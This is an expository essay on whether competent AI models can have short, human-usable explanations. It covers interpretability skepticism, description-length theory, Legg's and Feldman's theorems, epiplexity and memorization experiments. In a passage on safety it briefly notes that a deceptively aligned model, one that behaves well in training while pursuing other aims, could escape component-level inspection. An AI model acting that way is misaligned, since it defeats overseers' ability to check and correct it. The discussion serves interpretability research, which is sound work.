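# Is Competence on Rare Cases at Odds with Simple Explanation?

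## The argument that rare cases rule out simple explanation

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs are good. No engineer chooses the individual weights, and a person reading them would learn almost nothing about what the network will do. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain trained networks. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer them by finding the parts of a network responsible for a task and working out what procedure those parts carry out.

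Some researchers think the search for simple explanations of capable models is bound to fail. A simple explanation here means a description of a model's behavior short enough for a person to hold in mind and use to predict what the model will do. These researchers argue that much of a capable model's complexity handles rare cases that no short rule covers, so any short description leaves out the cases that matter most for safety.

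People who discuss this objection tend to treat three claims as one: that a capable model takes a great many bits to describe, that people cannot understand it, and that people cannot understand whether it is safe. The first claim does not imply the second, since a telephone directory is long but easy to understand. The second does not imply the third, since someone who cannot follow a chess program's choice of moves can still be certain that it will never play an illegal one.

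### From terabytes to a paragraph

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, gave the argument its current form and directed it at mechanistic interpretability in particular. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory can be only roughly a paragraph long, less than a kilobyte. The explainer must therefore shrink the model about a billionfold. If anyone could do that, they reason, engineers could probably simplify the model itself by orders of magnitude, and nobody would have needed so large a system in the first place. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved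 "ages ago".

An edge case is a rare input on which the usual rule gives the wrong answer or none. A long tail is a large number of kinds of case, each rare, that together make up a sizeable share of all cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott grant that researchers can compress a model considerably by picking out its core features. But they argue that this loses the long tail of edge cases, which much of the model's complexity was there to handle. Edge cases are also "often where risks arise", so an interpretation that cannot predict them is of little use for safety. They also cite the psychologist Bob Rehder's remark that looking for explanations can lead learners to overlook exceptions.

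The AI Frontiers essay also cites two past studies. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared on a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that handled one task, but those parts did worse when the team slightly changed the task's format. Both results fit the argument's prediction that a simple explanation of a component will have exceptions. However, both studies examined single components with early methods, so they are weak evidence for a claim about what is possible.

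The size comparison is weaker than it looks, because engineers routinely shrink networks by pruning (removing weights) and quantization (storing weights with fewer bits). A model's file size is therefore only an upper limit on how long its description has to be. It is also doubtful that a model explainable in a paragraph could be replaced by something tiny, since a paragraph can explain how a telephone directory works without containing any of its numbers. The argument about edge cases depends on neither point and is the part worth testing.

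Hendrycks and Hiscott do not conclude that understanding is hopeless. They recommend working from the top down, as meteorologists do when they study weather systems instead of molecules. They favor representation engineering, a method for finding and manipulating patterns of activity spread across many neurons.

### Rules for Go and the color of tires

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) had made the same point six years earlier in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, a paper addressed mainly to neuroscientists. They compared tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules, ranked by importance, never loses. For Go, nobody knows a compact way to judge a position. They describe the rules of good Go play as heavy-tailed, meaning that after any small number of rules, the remaining ones still carry a lot of information about how to play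 better. People have long tried to distill Go into instruction books, largely without success.

Lillicrap and Kording attribute this more to the world than to the network. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. None of these facts follows from anything else. People know roughly 30,000 categories of object, each with its own collection of such facts, and a system that matches human performance has to get them from somewhere. Lillicrap and Kording contrast these facts with the code that trains a network, which is a few pages long and which practitioners understand. They advise neuroscientists to study how brains learn and to stop expecting a compact account of what brains have learned. In *The Bitter Lesson*, also from 2019, the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton similarly calls the contents of minds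 "tremendously, irredeemably complex".

Lillicrap and Kording qualify this argument. They write that compactness is necessary for understanding "at least so far", and they suggest that someone look for a proof that trained networks are beyond understanding, conceding that they have none. They also report that in 2019 researchers could compress networks that classify photographs to about 100,000 adjustable numbers, but the compressed networks were still unreadable.

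In 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagined a powerful AI built from code that people wrote and understood, and asked whether that code would include the fact that tires are usually black. If it did, it would also need to cover the many types of tire, the ones that are not black, how mud changes their color, and similar details about everything else in the world, which would make it too long to understand. If it did not, the code would have to be a learning algorithm that picks up such facts. That algorithm might be simple and legible, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, whose learned weights nobody could read. Byrnes's question extends the argument beyond neural networks, because any competent system has to store such facts somewhere.

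Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) recounts how Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to encode common sense by hand, in logic. Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions, cost $200 million and took 2,000 person-years, but the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. The failure is consistent with common sense having a very long tail of rare cases, but also with logic being the wrong tool. People who argue from rare cases tend to overlook that a system can be far too long to hold in mind and still be readable line by line, as Cyc was.

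### Counting the bits

The argument needs a measure of simplicity, such as description length, which is the number of bits it takes to write something down in a stated language. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates this with strings of 10,000 bits. A one-line program can print a string that repeats 0001. For a string of coin tosses, the shortest program almost certainly has to contain the whole string. A string with four times as many 0s as 1s, but no other pattern, falls in between and can be shortened only by a fixed fraction.

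The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Changing the programming language changes this number by at most a constant, which hardly matters for long objects but can matter a lot for short ones. No program can find the shortest description of every object it is given. For example, a short program generates the digits of π, but they look random to anyone who does not recognize them. So when researchers remove every short regularity they can find from a model's behavior and call the rest incompressible, meaning that it can only be listed, what remains depends on their search as well as on the model.

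Most practical work uses the minimum description length principle, or MDL. Under MDL, a researcher chooses the hypothesis H that minimizes L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data D given H. *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Quinlan and Rivest, 1989) illustrates this with a message. A sender and a receiver both have a table of cases, but the receiver's copy lacks the column of answers. The sender transmits a rule that predicts the answers, then lists the cases where the rule is wrong. The best rule gives the shortest total message.

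Suppose the table has a million cases, each with a yes or no answer, and a rule of 1,000 bits gets 99% of them right. The sender still has to identify 10,000 exceptions. Under Quinlan and Rivest's scheme the sender first states how many there are, which costs about 20 bits, and then says which 10,000 of the million they are. The number of possible sets is the binomial coefficient C(1,000,000, 10,000), so singling one out costs

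log₂ C(1,000,000, 10,000) ≈ 80,800 bits,

or about 81,000 in round numbers, a little over eight bits per exception. The receiver flips the rule's answer on those cases and has the complete column.

| Part of the message | Bits | Share of the message | Answers it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 1,000 | about 1% | 990,000 |
| List of exceptions | about 81,000 | about 99% | 10,000 |

The column would take a million bits without any rule, so the rule shortens the message by more than 900,000 bits. But nearly all of the remaining message consists of exceptions.

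If another 1,000-bit rule covered exactly half of the exceptions, the whole message would fall from about 82,000 bits to about 47,000. Near this density, removing an exception from the list saves about 6.6 bits, so a further 1,000-bit rule shortens the message only if it covers more than about 150 exceptions. If a real pattern takes 1,000 bits to state and governs only 100 of the million cases, those cases stay on the list as if they were accidents. Quinlan and Rivest's method deliberately leaves out dependencies that show up in only a few cases, because in noisy data such patterns are often flukes and a smaller tree does better on new cases. In a domain where the rare patterns are real, the method discards knowledge by leaving them out.

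### Four premises

Stated with these concepts, the argument rests on four premises, and evidence could count against any of them.

The argument assumes that the tasks people care about have long tails. Tic-tac-toe does not, and Lillicrap and Kording themselves cite the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns as a brain function that seems simple enough to model well. Language, driving and medicine plausibly have long tails, but how heavy those tails are is an empirical question, and the 1% in the example above is arbitrary.

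The argument also assumes that doing well on rare cases requires memorizing exceptions. A model has memorized a training example if it gets the example right only because it was in the training data. This part of the argument is easy to overstate, because rare cases need not be irregular. Almost any multiplication of two eight-digit numbers is one that nobody has ever typed into a calculator, but a calculator can do it without storing the answer. A model might likewise handle many rare inputs by applying something general. Shane Legg's 2006 theorem that predictors of complex sequences must themselves be complex ties hard tasks to long programs, but a long program need not be a list of exceptions. Experimenters can test the assumption by taking memorized examples away and seeing what the model can no longer do.

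Of the four claims, the claim that a short explanation omits the exceptions is the closest to arithmetic, since 1,000 bits cannot encode 81,000 bits of arbitrary detail. Researchers can test directly how much a real simplification loses in two ways. In distillation, they train a second, usually simpler model to imitate the first one's outputs. In rule extraction, they derive explicit rules or a decision tree that imitate the network. Both methods let them measure fidelity, the share of inputs on which the simplified model agrees with the original. If a network answered all million cases correctly, the 1,000-bit rule would have 99% fidelity as an explanation of it.

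Whether 99% agreement is good depends on which error counts. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, distinguishes expected error, the average disagreement over the inputs one expects to meet, from worst-case error, the largest disagreement on any input. The rule in the example has an expected error of 1%, but its worst-case error is the maximum possible because it gives the opposite answer on 10,000 inputs. Rao also proves that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must differ from it on some input, because an explanation that agreed everywhere would itself be a shorter program for the same behavior. The theorem is sound, but it does not establish how many inputs are affected or whether they matter.

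A short explanation can also be incomplete without misleading anyone if it marks the cases it doesn't cover. Suppose all 10,000 exceptions fall within an easily described group of 20,000 cases. A rule that excludes that group leaves 2% of cases unexplained and is right on all the rest. Whether this works for real models depends largely on whether their edge cases cluster like this, which researchers could investigate.

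Finally, the argument assumes that safety depends on the exceptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that edge cases are often where risks arise, which is hard to dispute for a self-driving car. But a disposition to deceive users might show up across thousands of ordinary conversations, and it would then belong to the regular part of the model's behavior, which a short description can capture. The AI Frontiers essay seems to rely on this when it recommends representation engineering, which it reports has made models more honest and more robust to attack. Those results require something like honesty to have a fairly compact representation inside the model that can be adjusted. And if losing edge cases rules out mechanistic explanations, it should also count against top-down ones, because they are short too.

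### Nearly all the answers, or nearly all the description

Skeptics of simple explanation point out that the message in the example is 99% exceptions. Someone who has grasped the rule has grasped about a hundredth of what the network holds, and can't tell where the rest will matter. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) gives this argument a general form. It proves that four things cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance by the AI, an explanation people can interpret, and complete faithfulness of that explanation to the AI's behavior. The proof treats shortness as necessary for interpretability and shows that, when the environment is complex and the AI performs well, a completely faithful explanation has to be long. The paper recommends that researchers give up complete faithfulness and explain "only the parts that are important for applications".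 This leaves open which parts are important, so it is unlikely to reassure someone who thinks the edge cases are.

Researchers who defend interpretability emphasize that, in the same example, one rule gives 990,000 of the answers. Many would add that they never wanted to hold the whole message in mind. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) says that most interpretability methods look for short descriptions of what happens on each forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output. In the example, this description is always short, because it contains only the rule and, if the case is an exception, about 20 bits to identify it. Rao's analysis also supports this view, since an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to hold in one region of inputs.

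That answers the complaint about length, but only partly answers the one about safety. A person who can explain any case on request still has to know which cases to ask about, and nobody can ask about all of them. The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also minimizes the length of the description of the weights that a forward pass uses, which the paper calls only a proxy for a short description of the computation. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, adds that deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while it pursues other aims, would lie in how components interact, so a researcher could find every component simple and harmless and still miss it.

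Other replies depend on structure that nobody has found yet. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of papers, Anthropic's interpretability researchers ask how anyone could understand a model with many millions of features, and look to larger patterns such as families of related features. The hope is that one more rule will cover many of the cases that would otherwise be listed separately. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) disputes the view that quality and interpretability inevitably conflict. Potts argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so understanding them should be easier than understanding living things, and biologists have not given up. This is a fair reply to defeatism, but full access to a system does not make its description any shorter. Lillicrap and Kording had already acknowledged that we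 have full access, and found that it did not help them much.

Interpretability researchers have since disagreed about how complete an understanding to aim for. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work and points to progress toward circuits that are simpler and rigorously faithful. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, instead described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* judging the team's work by testable tasks that stand in for safety problems in current models. By that standard, a partial explanation can succeed without accounting for every exception, provided the tasks include the rare inputs on which it is most likely to fail.

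## Theorems on how complex an accurate predictor must be

Whether a partial explanation is good enough depends partly on how much a competent model has to contain. Engineers can measure a particular model, but they can't learn from that whether a much smaller one would have done as well. Theorems can sometimes settle that question for the tasks they cover. Skeptics of readable AI tend to cite a theorem about a predictor that must cope with every pattern up to some level of complexity. Other theorems, about learners that see many kinds of case only once, bear more directly on rare cases.

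### A sequence built to defeat its predictor

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) examines whether a short program could be a very general predictor. Legg considered infinite sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can print. A predictor is a program that reads the symbols so far and guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong. Legg put no limit on the predictor's running time, memory or data, so any lower bound on the complexity of these idealized predictors also applies to real ones.

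For any predictor p of binary sequences, there is a sequence on which p is wrong at every step. Its first symbol is the opposite of what p predicts from an empty input, and each later symbol is the opposite of what p predicts after reading the symbols before it. For example, if p first predicts 0 and afterwards predicts a repeat of the last symbol it read, the sequence is 101010...

A program that prints this sequence needs only a copy of p and a few lines of code that run p and flip its answers. Let K(p) be the length of the shortest program that does what p does, and let c be the length of those added lines, which is the same for every predictor. The complexity of the sequence is at most K(p) + c.

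Now suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It does not learn the sequence built against it, so that sequence must have a complexity greater than n. Together these facts give

n < K(p) + c, and therefore K(p) > n − c.

If the flipping code took 200 bits, a predictor that learned every sequence of complexity up to a million bits would have to be longer than 999,800 bits. Random guessing does not avoid this requirement, because the sequence can always continue with whichever symbol the predictor is less likely to guess.

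Legg also described a predictor only slightly longer than n bits that learns every such sequence, so the bound is nearly exact. The predictor stores h, the number of programs up to n bits long that print symbols forever. At each step it runs all programs up to n bits long side by side until h of them have printed enough symbols, picks one whose output matches the sequence so far, and copies that program's next symbol. Without h, it could wait forever for programs that have stopped printing. Storing h takes about n + 1 bits, plus about 2 log₂(n + 1) bits to mark where the number ends. For n equal to a million, the total is about 41 bits more than n, plus some fixed code.

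This predictor is about as complex as the theorem requires, but one paragraph can explain how it works. Nearly all of its length is a single number. Nobody could work out h for a large n, so the explanation would not help anyone forecast a particular guess, but it does show that the guesses will eventually all be right. The theorem alone therefore gives no reason to think that a powerful predictor must be hard to understand.

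### Whether any real task includes every sequence

The theorem applies to a predictor that learns all sequences up to some complexity. A single sequence can be very complex and still easy to learn. For example, a program that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence of a million random bits followed by 0s forever. Legg points out that one short program can learn any sequence that repeats a random string, however long the string.

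The always-0 program succeeds because Legg's definition of learning allows any finite number of mistakes, which makes the theorem a poor fit for the argument from rare cases. A predictor could get all of a million arbitrary exceptions wrong, each occurring only once, and still count as having learned the sequence, even though those mistakes are the failures people worry about in a deployed system.

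Some individual sequences require a predictor about as complex as they are, but Legg proved that these sequences are also very hard to compute. If some program can print a sequence and reach its nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large n, then one fixed, short predictor learns that sequence. After reading n symbols, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next symbol using the first program whose output matches what it has read. Only sequences that no program can print within the 2ⁿ limit can require a complex predictor, and language, driving and medicine seem unlikely to produce such sequences.

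The short predictor is too slow to use in practice. After 100 symbols it would have to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, roughly 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total. A predictor that has to answer within a second may well need to be much longer, but the theorem gives no figure for how much. Legg notes that the proof also works for measures of complexity that count running time. But on a measure that adds time to length, a predictor can meet the bound by being slow instead of long. Legg thought the next step was probably to restrict both the sequences and the predictors, which he expected to make the analysis much harder.

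### The theorem in arguments about readable AI

In the 2025 essay *Glass box learners want to be black box*, the AI researcher Cole Wyeth considered whether someone could make general intelligence safe by writing an elegant, readable program for it. Wyeth thinks that a fairly short program is possible, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. Wyeth gives several reasons, including Legg's theorem, but describes the essay at the start as "intuitive speculation".

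One objection is that the procedure for training a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, is already fairly short. Wyeth replies that people use the finished language model and don't care how well the procedure predicts during training. The finished model picks up new patterns from the text it is given, and it is highly complex.

That reply applies the theorem to the right object, but the theorem's condition still fails, because no language model learns every sequence that a program of its own length can print. The theorem therefore cannot be why language models are so large. Their training data is a more plausible reason. Steven Byrnes, whose question about black tires came up in the discussion of this essay, said there that his own argument rested on the complexity of the world instead.

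Wyeth concludes that a short program is not safe just because it is short, and that a complicated program that optimizes the same thing may be about as safe.

In another online discussion that year, a critic cited Legg's theorem against Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher who hopes to build powerful systems around a model of the world that people can read. Ruthenis answered that something with high Kolmogorov complexity need not be disorganized. No one can hold all of Wikipedia in mind, but people use it easily because its structure lets them find the part they need. Ruthenis expects the world to break down into modules similarly. The critic still doubted that a system could be both powerful enough to matter and easy to interpret.

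Ruthenis is right that the theorem is only about length. But people can navigate Wikipedia because its editors gave it titles, links and categories, and nothing comparable happens when training adjusts a network's weights. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks have a structure that people could navigate.

### Examples that appear only once

Theorems about memorization are closer to the argument from rare cases, because they are about how many mistakes a predictor makes on a finite amount of data. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) tries to explain why the best image classifiers fit almost all of their training labels, including those of odd and mislabeled images. Under classical theory, fitting the labels of such images is a bad idea, because it makes a model more complex and seems to teach it nothing general.

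In Feldman's model, the data come from many groups. Pictures of birds, for instance, can be grouped by species, angle and background. All members of a group have the same label. Some groups are much more common than others, but many rare groups together make up a good part of the data. A learning algorithm receives n labeled examples, with no advance information about how common any particular group is.

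Some groups will turn up exactly once in the training data. If the trained model gets such an example wrong, it will also get later members of the same group wrong, so the mistake costs as much as the group is common. The learner cannot observe that frequency, but one appearance is some evidence about it. A group with frequency α appears exactly once among n examples with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. Weighting each possible frequency by this probability gives the average frequency of a once-seen group,

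τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where E denotes the average over the frequencies a group might have. Feldman's theorem is that the expected error of any learning algorithm exceeds the best achievable error by at least τ₁ times the expected number of once-seen examples that its model gets wrong.

Suppose there are n = 50,000 training examples, 10,000 of them seen once, and τ₁ is 1/(2n), or one in 100,000. A model that gets all 10,000 wrong has an error rate at least 10 percentage points above the best possible. If it guesses their labels from ten equally likely options, it gets about 9,000 wrong, and the minimum gap is about 9 points. With two equally likely labels, the minimum gap is about 5 points.

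These assumptions are close to a case Feldman worked out, in which group frequencies follow Zipf's law. The second most common group is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on. With 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten labels, a model that fails to fit these examples loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, when even the best algorithm has an error rate of 15%.

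The loss in accuracy depends on how well the data cover the groups. Feldman also calculated it for a learner with limited memorization, meaning that training on an example raises the chance of getting that example right by at most 50 percentage points, again assuming Zipf's law and ten labels.

| Groups | Training examples | Best possible error | Error added by the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
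| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If a dataset mixes a well-covered population with a poorly covered one, limiting memorization hurts the poorly covered population more than twice as much as the well-covered one.

To achieve the lowest error, a learner has to memorize useless examples along with useful ones. Feldman illustrates this with a population in which half of the data comes from groups of frequency 1/n and half from groups of frequency 1/n², where n is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, about 9,200 of those seen once come from the more common groups and are worth memorizing. Another 25,000 or so come from groups so rare that they will almost certainly never appear again. The learner can't distinguish the two kinds from a single appearance, so it has to memorize all 34,200. A learner given the true frequencies could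 skip the 25,000 and lose about a thousandth of a percentage point of accuracy.

A long tail does not always make memorization worthwhile. Feldman proves that if no groups have frequencies near 1/n, where n is the number of examples in the dataset, ignoring every example seen only once barely increases the error, even when such examples make up much of the data. The benefit of memorization comes from groups just common enough to appear about once in the dataset. So the theorem supports the claim that accuracy requires storing exceptions, but only for moderately rare ones. It does not imply that a learner must get a one-in-a-billion case right, however disastrous a mistake there would be, because that mistake would barely change the average error.

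By the theorem, a learner is less accurate if it fails to fit examples it has seen only once. Fitting them requires memorization only if the learner cannot work out their labels from the other examples. A learner can be unable to do this even when the labels follow a short rule, if no practical algorithm can find that rule. Feldman notes that this is true of labels from a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to any efficient program. Exceptions may therefore follow a rule even if a model has memorized them.

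Real images rarely repeat exactly, so Feldman extends the theorem to groups of similar inputs, as long as a model's answer for one member tends to match its answers for the others. The weaker this tendency, the smaller the extra error from not fitting rare examples. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory on real image datasets by removing memorized examples.

### Learners that have to store whole examples

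In Feldman's theorem, the learner has to store only an example's label, which may be a single bit. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) found tasks in which accurate learners have to store nearly everything about many examples.

One task is a simplified version of predicting text. Each group has its own random string of d bits. A training example consists of the group's name, the beginning of its string up to a random point, and the next bit as the label. Noise flips some of the bits. At test time, the learner sees another beginning from one of the groups and must predict the next bit. Since the test can stop anywhere, any bit of the training example could be the answer, and a learner that has seen only one example from the group has no other source for that bit.

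If all groups are equally common and there are as many examples as groups, about 37% of the examples are each the only one from its group. With 50,000 examples and strings of 1,000 bits, that is about 18,400 examples averaging 500 bits each. As a learner's error approaches the best possible, its model must contain nearly all of these 9.2 million bits. Some of this information is a worthless record of which bits the noise flipped. If the noise flipped 5% of the bits, that record would make up about 29% of the information in the examples.

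These results hold for every learning algorithm, not only neural networks. Brown and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, including neural networks, on artificial data from a related task. They queried the trained classifiers without inspecting their internals and recovered, on average, more than 97% of the bits of the examples that had appeared only once in the training data.

A follow-up, *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025), likewise concludes that learners have to memorize data in certain tasks with long binary inputs and only one relevant example. It is less certain how far these results apply to real data. Brown and colleagues assume in their proofs that the groups are independent, so examples from one group reveal nothing about another. They call this a significant simplification for language and images, though they expect weaker results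 to hold without it. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), also calls it unclear whether the theorems apply to more typical datasets.

Real facts carry information about one another, which should reduce how much a learner has to store. They can also be more useful than isolated entries in a list. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can use rare things it has memorized to handle new combinations of them. If so, deleting a memorized example could reduce a model's accuracy on more than the group that example came from.

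### What the finished function needs

These theorems apply to a learner with limited data. They do not limit how short the finished function could be if someone already knew the rule. As Brown and colleagues explain, a learner that knew the exact data distribution could ignore its training examples and write down the best classifier directly, and that classifier would contain no information about the particular examples.

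Their second task shows how large the difference can be. The learner has to name the group that a long binary string belongs to. Strings in the same group always have the same values at a small set of positions, and the rest of each string is random. A single example doesn't reveal which positions are fixed, so an accurate learner has to keep a sizeable fraction of the string. With a couple of dozen examples, the learner can see which positions never vary, and it needs to record only a few of them to recognize new members.

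Suppose there are 50,000 groups and each string is a million bits long. Locating one position takes 20 bits, and stating its value takes one more. If about two dozen positions suffice, the learner can store a group in roughly 500 bits, whereas a learner with one example would need hundreds of thousands. These figures leave out constant factors, which do not affect the general result. Brown and colleagues show that the required model size falls gradually as the learner gets more data.

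A trained model may therefore be long partly because there was too little training data to determine what mattered. Someone who explains the model afterwards can use more data than the learner had, or query the model as often as they like. They might then be able to remove much of the model's content without changing its outputs on realistic inputs.

However, more information does not always make a shorter function possible. If 25,000 groups have unrelated yes-or-no labels, any function that gets them all right must contain about 25,000 bits. The theorems don't establish how much of a real model is like these labels and how much is like the superfluous bits in the second task.

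The distinction also applies to Legg's theorem. A predictor that must work for every sequence of complexity up to n needs about n bits. Once the sequence is known, the program that prints it is enough to predict it, and that program may be very short.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is incompressible

The skeptics' case would be stronger if they could prove that a particular trained model has no much shorter description, but in general they can't. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose one could. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This second program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet by definition no program shorter than a million bits can print that string, which is a contradiction.

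The mathematician Gregory Chaitin used the same idea to show that proofs have a similar limit. He replaced the step that computes complexity with a search through all possible proofs, which leads to the same contradiction. Therefore, for any consistent formal system of mathematics, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove that any specific string has complexity greater than L, although nearly all strings do. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that L is often no more than a few thousand bits, whereas frontier AI models hold terabytes.

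In a related result, Legg proved that above a complexity of roughly 1,000 bits, it is impossible to prove that a given predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity, even though such predictors exist.

Compressing a model therefore gives only an upper bound on how long a description its behavior requires. If a researcher shrinks a 10-gigabyte model to 4 gigabytes without changing its behavior, the behavior takes at most 4 gigabytes to describe, plus the length of the program that unpacks the file. Even if every further attempt fails, the true figure might be 3.9 gigabytes or 3.9 kilobytes. One good compression would thus prove optimists right about a model, but no number of failures would prove them wrong.

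Random data, such as a record of coin tosses, is an exception, at least for practical purposes. There are so few short programs that fewer than one in 2ᶜ strings of a given length can be shortened by c bits or more. Researchers can therefore measure how many bits a network stores per parameter by training it on random strings. Nobody can be as sure that the colors of balloons, or anything else a model learns from the world, can't be compressed.

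### Observers with limited computation

Kolmogorov complexity can also greatly understate how hard something is to use. A short program can play perfect Go by following every possible continuation to the end of the game and choosing the move with the best guaranteed result. Perfect Go is therefore simple by this measure, even though no computer could ever finish the calculation.

Finzi and colleagues discuss a similar case. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that plays chess and other board games at a superhuman level, learned from the rules without any human games. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so the trained network has low Kolmogorov complexity. Yet its weights take up megabytes and contain knowledge of openings, tactics and strategy that nobody can get just by reading the rules.

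They propose measures that take the observer's computing power into account. Fix a time limit T. Consider all programs P that run within the limit and assign a probability to each possible dataset X. Choose the program that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average number of bits still needed to write down the data with the program's help. The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, a contraction of "epistemic complexity". The second term is its time-bounded entropy, or the part that remains unpredictable to an observer with that much time.

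This is the minimum description length principle with a time limit. In the earlier example of a million cases, if no program within the time limit can improve on the rule and its list of exceptions, the epiplexity is about 1,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy about 81,000 bits. A program with more time might find a pattern among the exceptions, and some of the bits counted as entropy would then count as epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues expect that epiplexity will typically rise and entropy fall as computing power grows.

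Pseudorandom generators show why the time limit matters. They stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can tell apart from coin tosses. The string has low Kolmogorov complexity because the generator and the seed are enough to reproduce it. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for efficient observers, its time-bounded entropy is nearly as large as possible, while its epiplexity is close to a small constant. If the 81,000 bits of exceptions came from a generator with a seed of a few hundred bits, they would have a short description, but anyone without the seed would still have to list them.

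An experiment with cellular automata shows that the length of a rule is a poor guide to what a predictor has to learn. Each automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. A rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbors. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to specify any of them. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict how a row of 64 cells would look after 48 updates. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted almost perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the data had high entropy but almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly with more computing power, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

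This weakens the inference from a complicated model to a complicated world. Lillicrap and Kording attributed the size of trained networks to the many arbitrary facts a network has to learn. Rule 54 and AlphaZero suggest that a predictor may also need many learned patterns when very short laws generate everything, if it lacks the time to apply those laws step by step.

The form of the task also affects how much structure a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on chess records that gave the moves before the final position, and others on records that gave the final position first. The second order is more difficult because the moves are hard to recover from the position, whereas working out the position from the moves is straightforward. With enough computing power, the models that saw the position first predicted the data less accurately but extracted more structure from it.

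Epiplexity does not distinguish rules from lists of arbitrary facts. Storing a recurring fact once in the program takes less space than spelling it out every time, so "tires are usually black" would count toward epiplexity, just as a law of physics would. A high value means that a predictor with limited time has to be long, but much of that length could be a list of separate facts.

Researchers can only estimate epiplexity, because nobody can search through all programs. Finzi and colleagues use neural networks in place of arbitrary programs and offer two methods. The simpler one adds up how far a network's prediction error during training exceeded its final error. This heuristic guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound. The more rigorous method trains a second network on data generated by the first and counts the bits needed to transmit that data. It yields an explicit code for the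 second network but takes two to ten times as long. The simpler method usually gives estimates several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

Lower bounds remain very weak. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow without limit, but the growth they prove is only logarithmic in the data's length. They acknowledge that this is a very modest amount of structure, and that estimates of epiplexity for some natural data grow much faster.

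## Experiments that take memorized examples away

Researchers cannot determine from theorems how much of a real network consists of stored exceptions, so they run experiments. They retrain a network without the examples it memorized, or remove the weights that seem to store them, and see which abilities get worse.

### Retraining image classifiers without some of their images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, ran the first direct test of Feldman's theorem that accurate learners have to fit rare examples. They gave each training example i a memorization score,

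mem(i) = P(correct on i | i in the training data) − P(correct on i | i left out),

where P is the probability over the randomness of training. If networks label a photo correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 15% of the time otherwise, its score is 0.8. A typical photo scores near 0, because the other photos teach the network enough to label it. The influence of a training example i on a test example j is the same difference, measured on j:

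infl(i, j) = P(correct on j | i in the training data) − P(correct on j | i left out).

Feldman and Zhang trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so any given image was missing for about 30% of the networks. This let them score every image using the same set of networks. Leaving out one image at a time would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training pictures in 100 classes, and 2,000 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

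The high-scoring images were a mix of unusual examples and mistakes. In a later talk, *Quantifying and Understanding Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Zhang showed some of ImageNet's peacock images. Ordinary peacocks had low scores, while white peacocks and pictures that were hard to classify had high ones.

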